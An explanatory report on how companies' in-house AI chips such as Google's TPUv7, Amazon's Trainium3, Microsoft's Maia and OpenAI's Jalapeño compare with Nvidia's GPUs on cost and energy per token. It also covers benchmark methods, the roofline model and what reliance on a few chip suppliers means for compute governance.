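# In-house AI chips, the leading GPUs, and what reliance on a few chip suppliers means for compute governance

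## What are in-house AI chips, and how is their efficiency measured?

An artificial-intelligence (AI) accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Nvidia leads the GPU market, and AMD is its main rival. Both sell merchant chips, which any buyer may order. An in-house chip is an accelerator that a company designs, often with a partner, mainly to run its own workloads or its own cloud service. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have in-house chip programmes. The first four are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale. They also buy Nvidia's GPUs, but they would like to depend on Nvidia less and pay less for computing. Whether their own chips help depends partly on the measure used, and companies quote several that sound alike.

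### What an accelerator does

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip multiplies a list of numbers by one matrix after another. Each weight used for that token, called an active weight, takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) puts the number of active weights in Amazon's open-weight model Ergo at 55 billion per token, which comes to roughly 110 billion operations. Training produces a model by repeating these multiplications over a vast body of text and adjusting the weights. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

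The weights are too large to fit on the processor, so they sit beside it in high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers join these stacks of memory chips to the processor in one component, a step called advanced packaging. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) lists 272 megabytes of memory on the processor of Microsoft's Maia 200 and 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory next to it, with a connection that carries 7 terabytes a second. The arithmetic units can perform 10.1 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers. The processor therefore has to fetch nearly all the data it works on, and this can easily take longer than the calculations.

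Whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip's speed depends on the stage of inference. When a model reads a prompt (prefill), the chip processes many tokens together, so it can fetch each weight and use it many times. When the model writes its answer (decode), it produces one token at a time for each request, and at every step the chip must reread the active weights and a stored record of the conversation so far. *Memory bound vs compute bound*, a glossary entry from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the public benchmark InferenceX, describes prefill as usually limited by arithmetic and decode as usually limited by memory.

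A rough calculation from Maia 200's figures shows how much memory speed can limit the chip. A four-bit weight takes up half a byte, so each byte read from memory brings two weights, enough for four operations on one user's next token. At 7 trillion bytes a second, that allows 28 trillion operations a second, less than 0.3 per cent of the chip's peak. The standard remedy is batching, in which the chip handles many users' requests together and uses each reading of the weights for all of them. About 360 requests would have to share each reading before arithmetic became the limit. The calculation leaves out the conversation records, which must be read separately for each request, so the chip's real performance would be somewhat further from its peak. Any accelerator with a similar ratio of arithmetic to memory speed has the same limitation.

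### GPUs and chips with a narrower purpose

A GPU can run almost any calculation that splits into many parallel parts, from graphics to weather simulation. Programmers control it through kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, comes with large libraries of kernels. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) traces how Nvidia turned a chip for shading pixels into one for AI. Nvidia added units for matrix multiplication with the Volta generation in 2017, then hardware for moving blocks of data between memory and processor with Hopper, and a separate memory for storing running totals with Blackwell. Amazon designed its Trainium line from the start to handle blocks of a matrix as the basic unit.

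The difference between GPUs and in-house chips is one of degree. Nvidia has removed many of the graphics units from its data-centre GPUs, and Maia 200 has a programmable processor beside each of its matrix units for operations other than matrix multiplication. A designer who knows the workload can leave out unneeded circuits and use the space and power elsewhere, but the chip will be a worse fit if the workload changes. According to an August 2026 piece in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, buyers of chips specialised for very fast replies, such as those from Cerebras and Groq, fix their share of fast capacity when they order, whereas the operator of a GPU fleet can shift machines between fast and ordinary service in software, hour by hour. Most in-house chips are less specialised than those from Cerebras and Groq.

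The main programmes are these:

- Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) handles both training and inference, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* covers two of its recent versions, Ironwood and TPUv8i.
- Amazon's current generation is Trainium3, which Amazon offers for training and already uses to serve models to its cloud customers.
- Microsoft's Maia 200, from January 2026, is for inference.
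- Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) runs Meta's own services and began with the models that rank posts and advertisements.
- OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference with language models; OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June with its partner Broadcom, nine months of work having taken it from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory.

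Amazon intends to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027, Xie and colleagues report, which would make it a merchant chip as well as an in-house one. Its successor, Trainium4, should arrive in the second half of 2027, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's annual cloud conference.

In-house AI chips are usually compared with the leading GPU, meaning Nvidia's newest data-centre system at the time. That system has changed from Hopper (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell (B200 and GB200), then Blackwell Ultra (B300 and GB300) and now Vera Rubin. The larger systems come as racks, such as the NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one scale-up domain, a group of accelerators with links so fast that they work almost as one machine. Microsoft gives 6,144 chips as the corresponding number for Maia 200, but those chips are directly linked only in groups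 of four and the rest of the traffic passes through Ethernet switches, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

### The measures that people confuse

Most specification sheets list peak operations per second at the top. This is the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy, and it depends on the number format. Maia 200's peak is 10.1 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, half that on eight-bit numbers, and about 1.3 quadrillion on sixteen-bit numbers. Comparing one chip's four-bit peak with another's eight-bit peak therefore overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of two.

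Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. For arithmetic, SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* defines it as the operations that the model logically requires, divided by those that the hardware could have delivered in the same time. Memory usually limits decode, so this number is low for decode even on a well-run system, and engineers look instead at the share of memory bandwidth in use. The "GPU utilisation" in ordinary monitoring tools is a different measure, which records only whether a kernel was present on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization* warns that the chip registers as busy even when the kernel occupies a single compute unit.

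GPUs also fall short of their peak memory bandwidth in practice. A server with eight B200 GPUs can in theory read 64 terabytes a second. Generating a token with the open model GLM-5, in a four-bit format, requires reading about 21 gigabytes of weights, so a single user could in principle receive about 3,000 tokens a second. In the August tests by SemiAnalysis, the best result with conventional software was about 256 tokens a second. Much of the difference comes from the time GPUs spend starting and synchronising kernels.

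Operations per watt is a chip's speed divided by its power draw. A watt is one joule per second, so the measure is equivalent to operations per joule of energy. Companies generally calculate it from peak speed and the chip's rated power. A figure calculated this way has all the faults of the peak figure and excludes the power used by cooling, networking and the rest of the building.

Tokens per megawatt divides useful output by the power of the whole facility. SemiAnalysis' version, in *Tokens per megawatt*, counts tokens per second for each megawatt of utility power the operator must provide, including losses and cooling. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), the first release of the benchmark that became InferenceX, estimated that on a mid-sized open model, Nvidia's H100 produces 900,000 tokens a second per megawatt and its B200 produces 2.8 million. A megawatt is a million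 joules a second, so those rates equal about 1.1 and 0.36 joules per token. Both figures use the power a site must reserve, which is usually more than the chips draw. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* therefore treats reserved power and chip readings as separate measures that should not be mixed.

Vendors like to use these measures. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin delivers "up to 30x" the throughput per megawatt of GB300, but this is the company's own measurement at a favourable point. OpenAI expects Jalapeño's performance per watt to be substantially better than the current state of the art, based on early tests done before it had final figures.

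Tokens per dollar replaces the power bill with the whole bill. Total cost of ownership is everything that a chip costs over its life, including purchase, power, cooling, networking and buildings, spread over the hours of its use. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per dollar* keeps one rate for companies that own their chips and another for those that rent them on three-year contracts, and a comparison has to stick to one or the other. People more often quote the inverse, the cost of a million tokens, for which SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the formula:

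cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second) × 1,000,000

Suppose, using invented numbers, that chip A costs \$3.00 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second. That is 7.2 million tokens an hour, at 42 cents per million. Chip B costs \$1.80 an hour and produces 1,500 tokens a second, or 5.4 million an hour. Its tokens cost 33 cents per million, so chip B is the better buy even though it is slower.

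### Speed for one user, output for all

The formula needs a value for tokens per second, which varies with the number of requests a chip processes together, called the batch size. Throughput is the number of tokens the chip produces per second for all users combined, while interactivity is the number each user receives per second. A larger batch raises throughput because the chip produces more tokens each time it reads the model's weights, but it lowers interactivity because each user waits longer for the next token.

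In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured in August 2026, raising interactivity about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user, cut throughput about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. If that GPU cost the same invented \$3.00 an hour as chip A, a million tokens would cost 14 cents at the slower setting and \$4.17 at the faster one, on the same hardware.

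The choice of operating point can therefore make a chip look better than it is, and SemiAnalysis warns that comparing chips at unequal interactivity can identify the wrong winner. A fair comparison holds interactivity equal, but the winner may still depend on the level chosen. When Chen, Patel and Nishball compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200 on a summarising task in October 2025, AMD's chip produced cheaper tokens below about 225 tokens per second per user, and Nvidia's produced cheaper ones above it. Software changes also affect the results, sometimes within days, which is why the benchmark initially ran every night. A ranking is nearly meaningless unless it states the date, the model and the level of interactivity.

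### Energy and money

A chip's efficiency can mean either its useful work per joule (physical efficiency) or its useful work per dollar (price efficiency). Chips that do well on one measure often do well on the other, but an in-house chip can do well on only one. Much of the disagreement about whether in-house chips are "efficient" comes from confusing the two measures.

Suppose that chips A and B each need 2 kilowatts of facility power, and that chip A uses 1 joule per token while chip B uses 1.33. Chip A is more energy-efficient, but chip B can still produce the cheaper token because energy is a small part of the total cost. Chen and colleagues (2025) put electricity and data-centre rent together at under 20 per cent of total cost, so a chip that produces 20 per cent fewer tokens per megawatt has a cost disadvantage of less than 4 per cent. In their account, the largest part is the hardware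 vendor's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after production costs. Some vendors had margins of up to 75 per cent, and at that level the buyer paid four times what the hardware cost to make, compared with twice the cost at a 50 per cent margin.

A company that makes its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's margin, but it must pay its engineers and design partner, and it bears the risk that the chip fails. If the design succeeds, the chip can be physically worse than a GPU and still save its owner money. Microsoft says that Maia 200 gives 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet, which could reflect a good design, a low purchase cost or some of each. For Trainium3 there is evidence of both. The *AWS Challenger* article credits Amazon's very cheap supply chain, but also finds that the chip reaches its full memory bandwidth with small transfers,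 which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do.

Physical efficiency matters even when energy is cheap, because many sites cannot obtain more power at any reasonable price. An operator there who uses a chip that produces 20 per cent fewer tokens per megawatt has 20 per cent fewer tokens to sell. Whether physical or price efficiency matters more to a buyer depends on whether the buyer is short of power or money.

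### Why computing power attracts governance

Governments take an interest in these chips because computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Compute governance is the use of computing power to observe, allocate or restrict AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the case for it on four properties. Computing power is detectable, because large-scale training and deployment take thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller or a state can keep a physical chip from a user much more easily than an algorithm or a copy of a trained model. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and check their speed, memory and connections. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips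 for others to design), makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The paper rates computing power high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. In-house chips most directly affect quantifiability and supply chain concentration. Each new programme adds a designer to a supply chain that has few, and each new kind of chip makes a simple count a less reliable measure of how much useful computing power an owner has.

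## Do in-house chips still trail the leading GPUs?

In late 2026, whether in-house chips trail the leading GPUs depends mostly on which generation of Nvidia hardware they are compared with. Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUv7 (Ironwood) generally match or beat Nvidia's Blackwell systems on tokens per dollar for inference. Trainium3 trails the newer Vera Rubin by a wide margin. OpenAI's Jalapeño may match Vera Rubin, though OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño in August. Most of the evidence is recent. SemiAnalysis published its first results for TPUv7 in September 2026, and Amazon submitted Trainium3 to the firm's test of coding agents only on 25 November.

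### A test built from coding sessions

That test is AgentX, which SemiAnalysis added to its InferenceX benchmark in August 2026. The older InferenceX tests send a chip single requests of fixed length, often 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of reply. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) argue in *AgentX* that this no longer resembles the work that fills data centres, because a coding agent holds a long session in which each request repeats nearly everything that came before. They collected 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at their own firm, and disguised the text but kept its pattern of repetition. The test replays the requests on their original schedule and varies the number of sessions running at once.

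*Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request in AgentX contains about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. In about 44 per cent of sessions, the agent also starts sub-agents, which are short-lived helpers with a fresh context. A system that still holds its record of the conversation can skip processing most of the prompt, while one that has lost the record must process all 142,000 tokens again. AgentX therefore tests not only arithmetic but also memory capacity and the software that sends each session back to the chips holding its record.

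A chip that does well on the fixed-length tests may still do poorly on long sessions. AMD's MI355X ran the large open model Kimi K3 on short single requests from the day the model came out, but Quilici and colleagues found the chip unusable on long sessions for the first week, at least with the standard open-source software.

Chip makers and open-source developers tune and submit the entries. SemiAnalysis calculates tokens per dollar by dividing each chip's speed by its own estimate of the chip's hourly cost, so every per-dollar result combines a measured speed with an estimated price.

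### Trainium3 and TPUv7 against Blackwell

On 27 November Chen and colleagues reported that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every accelerator in AgentX except Vera Rubin, across the whole range of interactivity (tokens per second per user). The test used GLM-5.2/5.3, an open 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in a four-bit format. Faisal reports that Trainium3 produced 1.98 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at about 140 tokens per second per user, 2.28 times as many at 250 and 2.01 times as many at 350. SemiAnalysis calls these numbers a preview and says they may change as validation continues.

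Trainium3 took longer than GB300 to start replying. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that, with both chips at peak performance, the 90th-percentile wait for the first token was 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and 1.8 seconds on GB300. Quilici and colleagues expect most production services for agents to keep this wait between 0.2 and 5 seconds, so Trainium3 is near the top of that range.

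Google's results are harder to read because TPUv7 has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips do. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, tested four models in AgentX:

- On GLM-5.2, with both sides using eight-bit numbers, TPUv7 gave 1.2 to 2.7 times the tokens per dollar of B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips still won when they switched to four bits, at some cost in the quality of the answers.
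- On Qwen3.5, TPUv7 beat GB300 at every level of interactivity when both used eight bits, and was at least level with GB300 on four bits.
- On Kimi K3 it was competitive with GB300, and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times the tokens per dollar of GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X.
- On Muse Spark Open, a model whose architecture Meta designed around GPUs, it was competitive but did not lead.

The benchmark can't establish whether Nvidia's hardware or the TPU is the better choice for running GLM-5.2, because that depends on how much accuracy the operator needs. An operator has good reason to run the model in four bits on Nvidia's hardware if users wouldn't notice the loss of quality, but would choose the TPU if it needed eight-bit accuracy.

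Nvidia did not accept the Qwen3.5 result. Shan and colleagues report that it had engineers and AI agents work through nights and weekends on a reply, but that its first counter-submission, using GB300 with four-bit numbers, was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than TPUv7 over most of the range. They think further work could give Nvidia a slight lead with four-bit numbers, but doubt that it can catch up on some models with eight-bit ones. Rankings this close can change through software alone. In August, new software moved Nvidia's B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X on another model.

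### Price or engineering?

SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs a hyperscaler \$1.05 an hour to own, 45 per cent of the \$2.31 for a GB300. This lower cost accounts for nearly all of Trainium3's twofold lead in tokens per dollar. Multiplying tokens per dollar by hourly cost gives each chip's hourly output, which is roughly equal for the two. Trainium3 produces about 10 per cent fewer tokens than GB300 at 140 tokens per second per user, 4 per cent more at 250, and 9 per cent fewer at 350.

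Nvidia's margin could account for the whole difference in cost between GB300 and Trainium3. Following the 2025 estimates by Chen, Patel and Nishball, suppose that four-fifths of GB300's \$2.31 an hour pays for hardware and that Nvidia earns a 75 per cent margin on all of it. With the hardware priced at production cost, the same machine would cost about 92 cents an hour, slightly less than Trainium3. This is a rough upper estimate of the margin's effect, since Nvidia does not supply all of a data centre's equipment.

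Even so, the engineering deserves some of the credit. Tom's Hardware's article *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* reported that the chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers was only about half that of Blackwell Ultra. Its memory bandwidth is 4.9 terabytes a second, against 8 for a B200. To match GB300, Trainium3 must therefore use a larger share of its peak speed and bandwidth. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from tests of individual parts of the chip, and deny that Amazon's cheap supply chain explains the whole lead. A chip with less hardware should also cost less to make, so engineering probably explains part of the low price too.

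The figures for TPUv7 follow the same pattern. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, compared it with Blackwell on single requests to Qwen3.5, all in eight-bit numbers. At 20 tokens per second per user, TPUv7 was about 5 per cent faster than B200 and gave 50 per cent more tokens per dollar. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost 18.1 cents on TPUv7 and 22.2 cents on B200, although TPUv7 produced about 14 per cent fewer tokens per hour, by the same arithmetic as above. Nvidia's GPUs were faster over most of the range. GB300 was also about 30 per cent better per dollar at mid-range response times when it used separate groups of chips for processing prompts and generating replies. Google's software for outside customers could not yet do this well in September but could by November, and that change produced the favourable Qwen3.5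 result in AgentX.

Those prices are for an outside buyer. SemiAnalysis estimates Google's own cost at \$1.03 per chip-hour, which implies that the outside buyer pays about 17 per cent more. At Google's cost, the lead over B200 rises from 50 per cent to 77 per cent. Amazon's customers will also pay more than Amazon's own cost when it starts selling Trainium3 in 2027. If Amazon's markup raised the hourly cost by half, Trainium3's advantage over GB300 would fall from 2–2.3 times to 1.3–1.5 times.

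If an in-house chip's cost advantage depends on Nvidia's high margins, it lasts only as long as Nvidia keeps its prices up. Nvidia could cut the price of Blackwell systems substantially and still make a profit. Hyperscalers would benefit from the cheaper GPUs, but their own chips would have less of a cost advantage.

### Vera Rubin

Most of the public evidence on Vera Rubin's speed comes from Nvidia. Faisal reports that, according to Nvidia's own numbers on the InferenceX dashboard, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Amazon could not close that gap through pricing, because it would have to cut the cost of a chip-hour from \$1.05 to about 32 cents.

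Combined with Trainium3's twofold lead over GB300, the figure suggests that Vera Rubin gives about seven times as many tokens per dollar as GB300. Nvidia claims far more in its marketing. It reports token costs 35 times lower than GB300's on agentic coding, as well as the thirtyfold gain in throughput per megawatt. Nvidia's developer site describes the throughput figure as a preview result, and both the site and the marketing use the words "up to". SemiAnalysis calculated a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt over the older GB200 from figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. The improvement for a typical buyer is probably closer to the lower estimates, which are still large for a single generation.

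TPUv7 is roughly level with GB300, so it must be well behind Vera Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google's next inference chip, TPU 8i, to be competitive because it has four-bit circuits. Google Cloud promises 80 per cent better performance per dollar than the previous generation, which would be far too little to make up a sevenfold difference. The forecast may still be right if four-bit arithmetic raises performance by more than that average, or if Nvidia's figures overstate Vera Rubin's advantage.

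Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, may not lead on every measure, even among GPUs. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports AMD's claim that its MI455X processed 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on the model DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, up to 30 per cent more than Vera Rubin's published result. AMD made the comparison itself, using the "offline" test, in which no user is waiting for a reply. That test favours throughput, so the result is a poor guide to interactive use.

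### Jalapeño and the dispute over tokens per megawatt

OpenAI has a better claim than Google or Amazon to have matched Vera Rubin. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the company's chip with GB200 and GB300 on three open models, using InferenceX's fixed-length test. It divides throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300. The fourth column below multiplies by rated power again to compare throughput per chip.

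| Model | Nvidia system | Peak throughput per kilowatt, Jalapeño ÷ Nvidia | Peak throughput per chip, Jalapeño ÷ Nvidia | Fastest speed for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.11 | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 694 against 182 |

On the two larger models, a GB300 produces more tokens than a Jalapeño but has twice the power rating. Jalapeño is much faster for a single user.

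Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory for *OpenAI Jalapeño*, although OpenAI supplied the numbers. They found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost every scenario, even after counting the power of the whole facility. Jalapeño also produced more output tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin did in the July figures, and about as many per dollar. The Vera Rubin figures included speculative decoding, in which the main model checks several quickly drafted tokens in one pass, but Jalapeño's did not. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño's results may improve considerably with it.

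This is the best evidence that a company can design a chip as efficient as Nvidia's newest, and here the advantage is in physical efficiency. But the test was easy. It used single, short requests and models that were not the latest, and OpenAI had published no AgentX results. Both sides were also using early hardware and software. The results suggest that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin were about equal on simple requests in August, but it was unknown which was better on long agentic sessions.

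Microsoft uses the same kind of measure for Maia 300, which it announced in October. Peddie's *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (2026) reports that the company expects the chip to deliver 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt than GPU systems. This figure is a forecast, since deployment starts in 2027. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) notes that practitioners have questioned the claim.

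OpenAI's data show how much a comparison between chips can depend on the settings used. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced 1.7 times as many tokens per kilowatt as GB300 when each ran at its most productive setting. At the fastest speed GB300 could offer a single user, Jalapeño produced 104 times as many. The chips, model and power ratings were the same in both comparisons, so someone could truthfully advertise either ratio.

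Throughput comparisons also depend on how tokens are counted. OpenAI's figures are for "mixed" tokens, which include both prompt and reply. In a test with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, eight-ninths of the total are prompt tokens, which the chip processes but doesn't have to generate. Power is also hard to compare. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew 550 or less in OpenAI's tests, and neither number includes the rest of the rack. A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts for 96 chips, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including switches, host processors and all other equipment.

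The choice of GPU for comparison matters most for Maia 300. If SemiAnalysis is right that Vera Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much per megawatt as GB200, a chip 40 per cent better than GB200 would still be far behind Vera Rubin, while a 40 per cent lead over Vera Rubin would make it one of the best in the world.

Tokens per megawatt is still a reasonable measure for a company like OpenAI, which, according to Shan and colleagues, is short of data-centre power rather than money. But such a company needs to see the whole curve rather than one point on it.

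Companies also compare new chips with their own older ones. Microsoft says that a Maia 300 rack produces up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack, partly because it holds twice as many chips. In January, Microsoft's *Maia 200* compared the Maia 200 chip with the newest hardware already in the company's fleet. Google Cloud advertised Ironwood as having ten times the peak performance of TPU v5p. Such figures show that a programme is progressing, but not whether it is catching up with Nvidia.

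### The moving target

An in-house chip can overtake one generation of GPUs just as the next arrives. The table gives the dates for the main comparisons.

| Chip | Launch | Date of comparison | Compared with | Newest Nvidia system then on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | September and November 2026 | B200, B300, GB300 | Vera Rubin |
| Trainium3 | December 2025 | November 2026 | B300, GB300 | Vera Rubin |
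| Maia 200 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Newest hardware in Microsoft's fleet | GB300 |
| Jalapeño | Unveiled June 2026 | August 2026 | GB200, GB300, early Vera Rubin figures | Vera Rubin (first shipments) |
| Maia 300 | Announced October 2026, deployment from 2027 | October 2026 (forecast) | "GPU systems" | Vera Rubin |

GB300 belongs to Blackwell Ultra, which was Nvidia's newest generation when Amazon launched Trainium3, so comparing the two is a fair test of chip design, and Amazon did well. But the public result came almost a year after the launch, partly because the software took so long to mature, and by then Vera Rubin had been shipping for about three months. A customer who read the result in November and wanted to buy Trainium3 outright would have to wait until 2027, so the relevant competitor for that customer is Vera Rubin.

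OpenAI has caught up with Nvidia in chip design but remains about a year behind in production volume. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia finished the tape-out of Rubin in October 2025, and OpenAI finished that of Jalapeño a month later. The gap then widened. Vera Rubin systems began to reach customers in August 2026, while OpenAI planned to install its first Jalapeño systems by the end of that year. Jalapeño production increases gradually through 2027, with most of the output due towards the end of the year.

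Nvidia's older chips also get faster as their software improves, so the date of a comparison matters even when the hardware stays the same. SemiAnalysis compared Vera Rubin's July results with GB200's results from 2025 because the software for each was then at a similar early stage. This is reasonable for judging the hardware, but a buyer choosing between the two systems in July would have wanted GB200's current, better results. New chips improve even faster. OpenAI more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some levels of interactivity in less than two weeks of testing.

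Nvidia's new releases matter less for the chips a company already owns. Amazon's Trainium3 chips did not become less productive when Nvidia's Vera Rubin arrived, and they will be worth running as long as the tokens they produce are worth more than their power and upkeep. New releases matter a great deal for the company's next order, and for any site short of power, where older chips take up capacity that newer ones could use better. In-house chips are improving too. A revised version of Jalapeño, which was already at the factory in August, should improve performance per watt by about 25 per cent, and Amazon expects Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. Whether these chips close the gap depends on what Nvidia is selling by then.

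### Training, and the programmes without results

Evidence on training is thinner than the evidence on inference above, and it is mostly indirect because it comes from which chips developers have chosen to use. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that TPUs and Trainium made up most of the infrastructure used to train and run Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3, which they considered the two best models at the time. Ibarra and colleagues write that Anthropic has also committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training.

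These cases show that in-house chips can train frontier models, but not what the training cost or how long it would have taken on Nvidia's hardware. Google's choice is weak evidence of how the chips compare because Google makes the TPU. Anthropic's is stronger because it could have spent the money on GPUs, though price or availability may have mattered more than speed. Only Google and Amazon can cite models of this rank trained on their chips. Jalapeño is not designed for training, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* points out, and Microsoft built both Maia 200 and Maia 300 for inference.

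AgentX also does not cover Meta's or Microsoft's chips. In August Shan and colleagues wrote that the two companies' programmes had not got off the ground despite many years of work. That understates Microsoft's progress, since its Maia 200 already runs its Copilot assistant. But neither company has published a result that would let outsiders compare its chip with a specific Nvidia generation on a specific model, so it is still safer to assume that their chips lag.

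Amazon's and Google's chips no longer lag Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra on inference cost, though Nvidia keeps an edge on some models in four-bit formats and its chips usually return the first token sooner. They do lag Vera Rubin, Trainium3 by a factor of about three if Nvidia's own figures are accurate. OpenAI's Jalapeño is behind in production but may not be behind in performance. Comparing it with Vera Rubin on AgentX would do much to settle the performance question.

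## Why can a chip with strong specifications do less useful work than a GPU?

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can do about six times as much four-bit arithmetic per second as Amazon's Trainium3, yet the two chips produced nearly the same number of tokens per hour in the AgentX test. A specification sheet lists a chip's upper limits, but the amount of useful work the chip does depends on which limit the workload reaches first and how much time is wasted. GPUs and in-house chips both fall short of their peaks, for largely the same reasons.

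### The roofline model

The roofline model finds the first limit from three numbers. Two describe the chip: its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth. The third describes the workload, and is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. The highest speed the chip can reach is the smaller of two values:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

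A graph of a chip's attainable speed against operations per byte is shaped like a roof. Speed rises in a straight line while memory bandwidth sets the limit, then stays flat once arithmetic does. The corner lies at the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Work to the left of the corner leaves arithmetic units idle because data arrives too slowly, while work to the right leaves some memory bandwidth unused.

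The table applies the model to four chips. The figures for Blackwell Ultra come from NVIDIA, those for OpenAI's Jalapeño from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and those for Maia 200 from Dighe and Levin. The Trainium3 figures are the speed of one core, as listed by Tom's Hardware, times the chip's eight cores. The last column assumes four-bit weights and a single user.

| Chip | Four-bit peak, quadrillion operations a second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Operations per byte at the corner | Attainable speed for one user, trillion operations a second |
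|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 15 | 8 | 1,875 | 32 |
| Jalapeño | 13.4 | 15.4 | 870 | 62 |
| Maia 200 | 10.1 | 7 | 1,443 | 28 |
| Trainium3 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 514 | 20 |

Writing a reply for one user allows only four operations per byte, as in the earlier Maia 200 calculation. That is far below every corner in the table, so only memory bandwidth matters. Blackwell Ultra's lead over Trainium3 shrinks from sixfold to 1.6-fold, and Jalapeño moves from second place to first. Batching many users together raises the number of operations per byte, but a chip with its corner at 1,875 needs a batch more than twice as large as one with its corner at 870 before it can use all its arithmetic capacity.

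A prompt of 8,000 tokens, by contrast, allows up to 32,000 operations per byte of weights, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit on all four chips. This may help explain why Trainium3 took longer than GB300 to return the first token in AgentX. Trainium3's software may also contribute, since Chen and colleagues single out that delay as something Amazon can still improve.

A modest peak speed can therefore be a sensible choice. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, put Trainium2's peak at about 226 sixteen-bit operations for each byte it can read from memory, against 300 to 560 for the H100, GB200 and Google's TPUv6e. They thought the lower ratio might suit new models better, because those models were doing less arithmetic for each weight they read. According to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Trainium2 trailed Nvidia's systems in many ways, but its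 cheap memory bandwidth helped Amazon win a very large contract with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted the chips for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text and learns from the results.

### Where the rest of the time goes

Real systems run well below their theoretical ceiling, particularly when they serve one user as fast as possible. In the earlier GLM-5 example, eight B200 GPUs need about 0.33 milliseconds to read the 21 gigabytes of weights for each token, which limits them to 3,047 tokens a second. The best conventional result was 256 tokens a second, or 3.9 milliseconds per token, which is twelve times as long. With longer prompts, the best result in SemiAnalysis' data was 181 tokens a second, even though that system used speculative decoding, which the ceiling doesn't account for.

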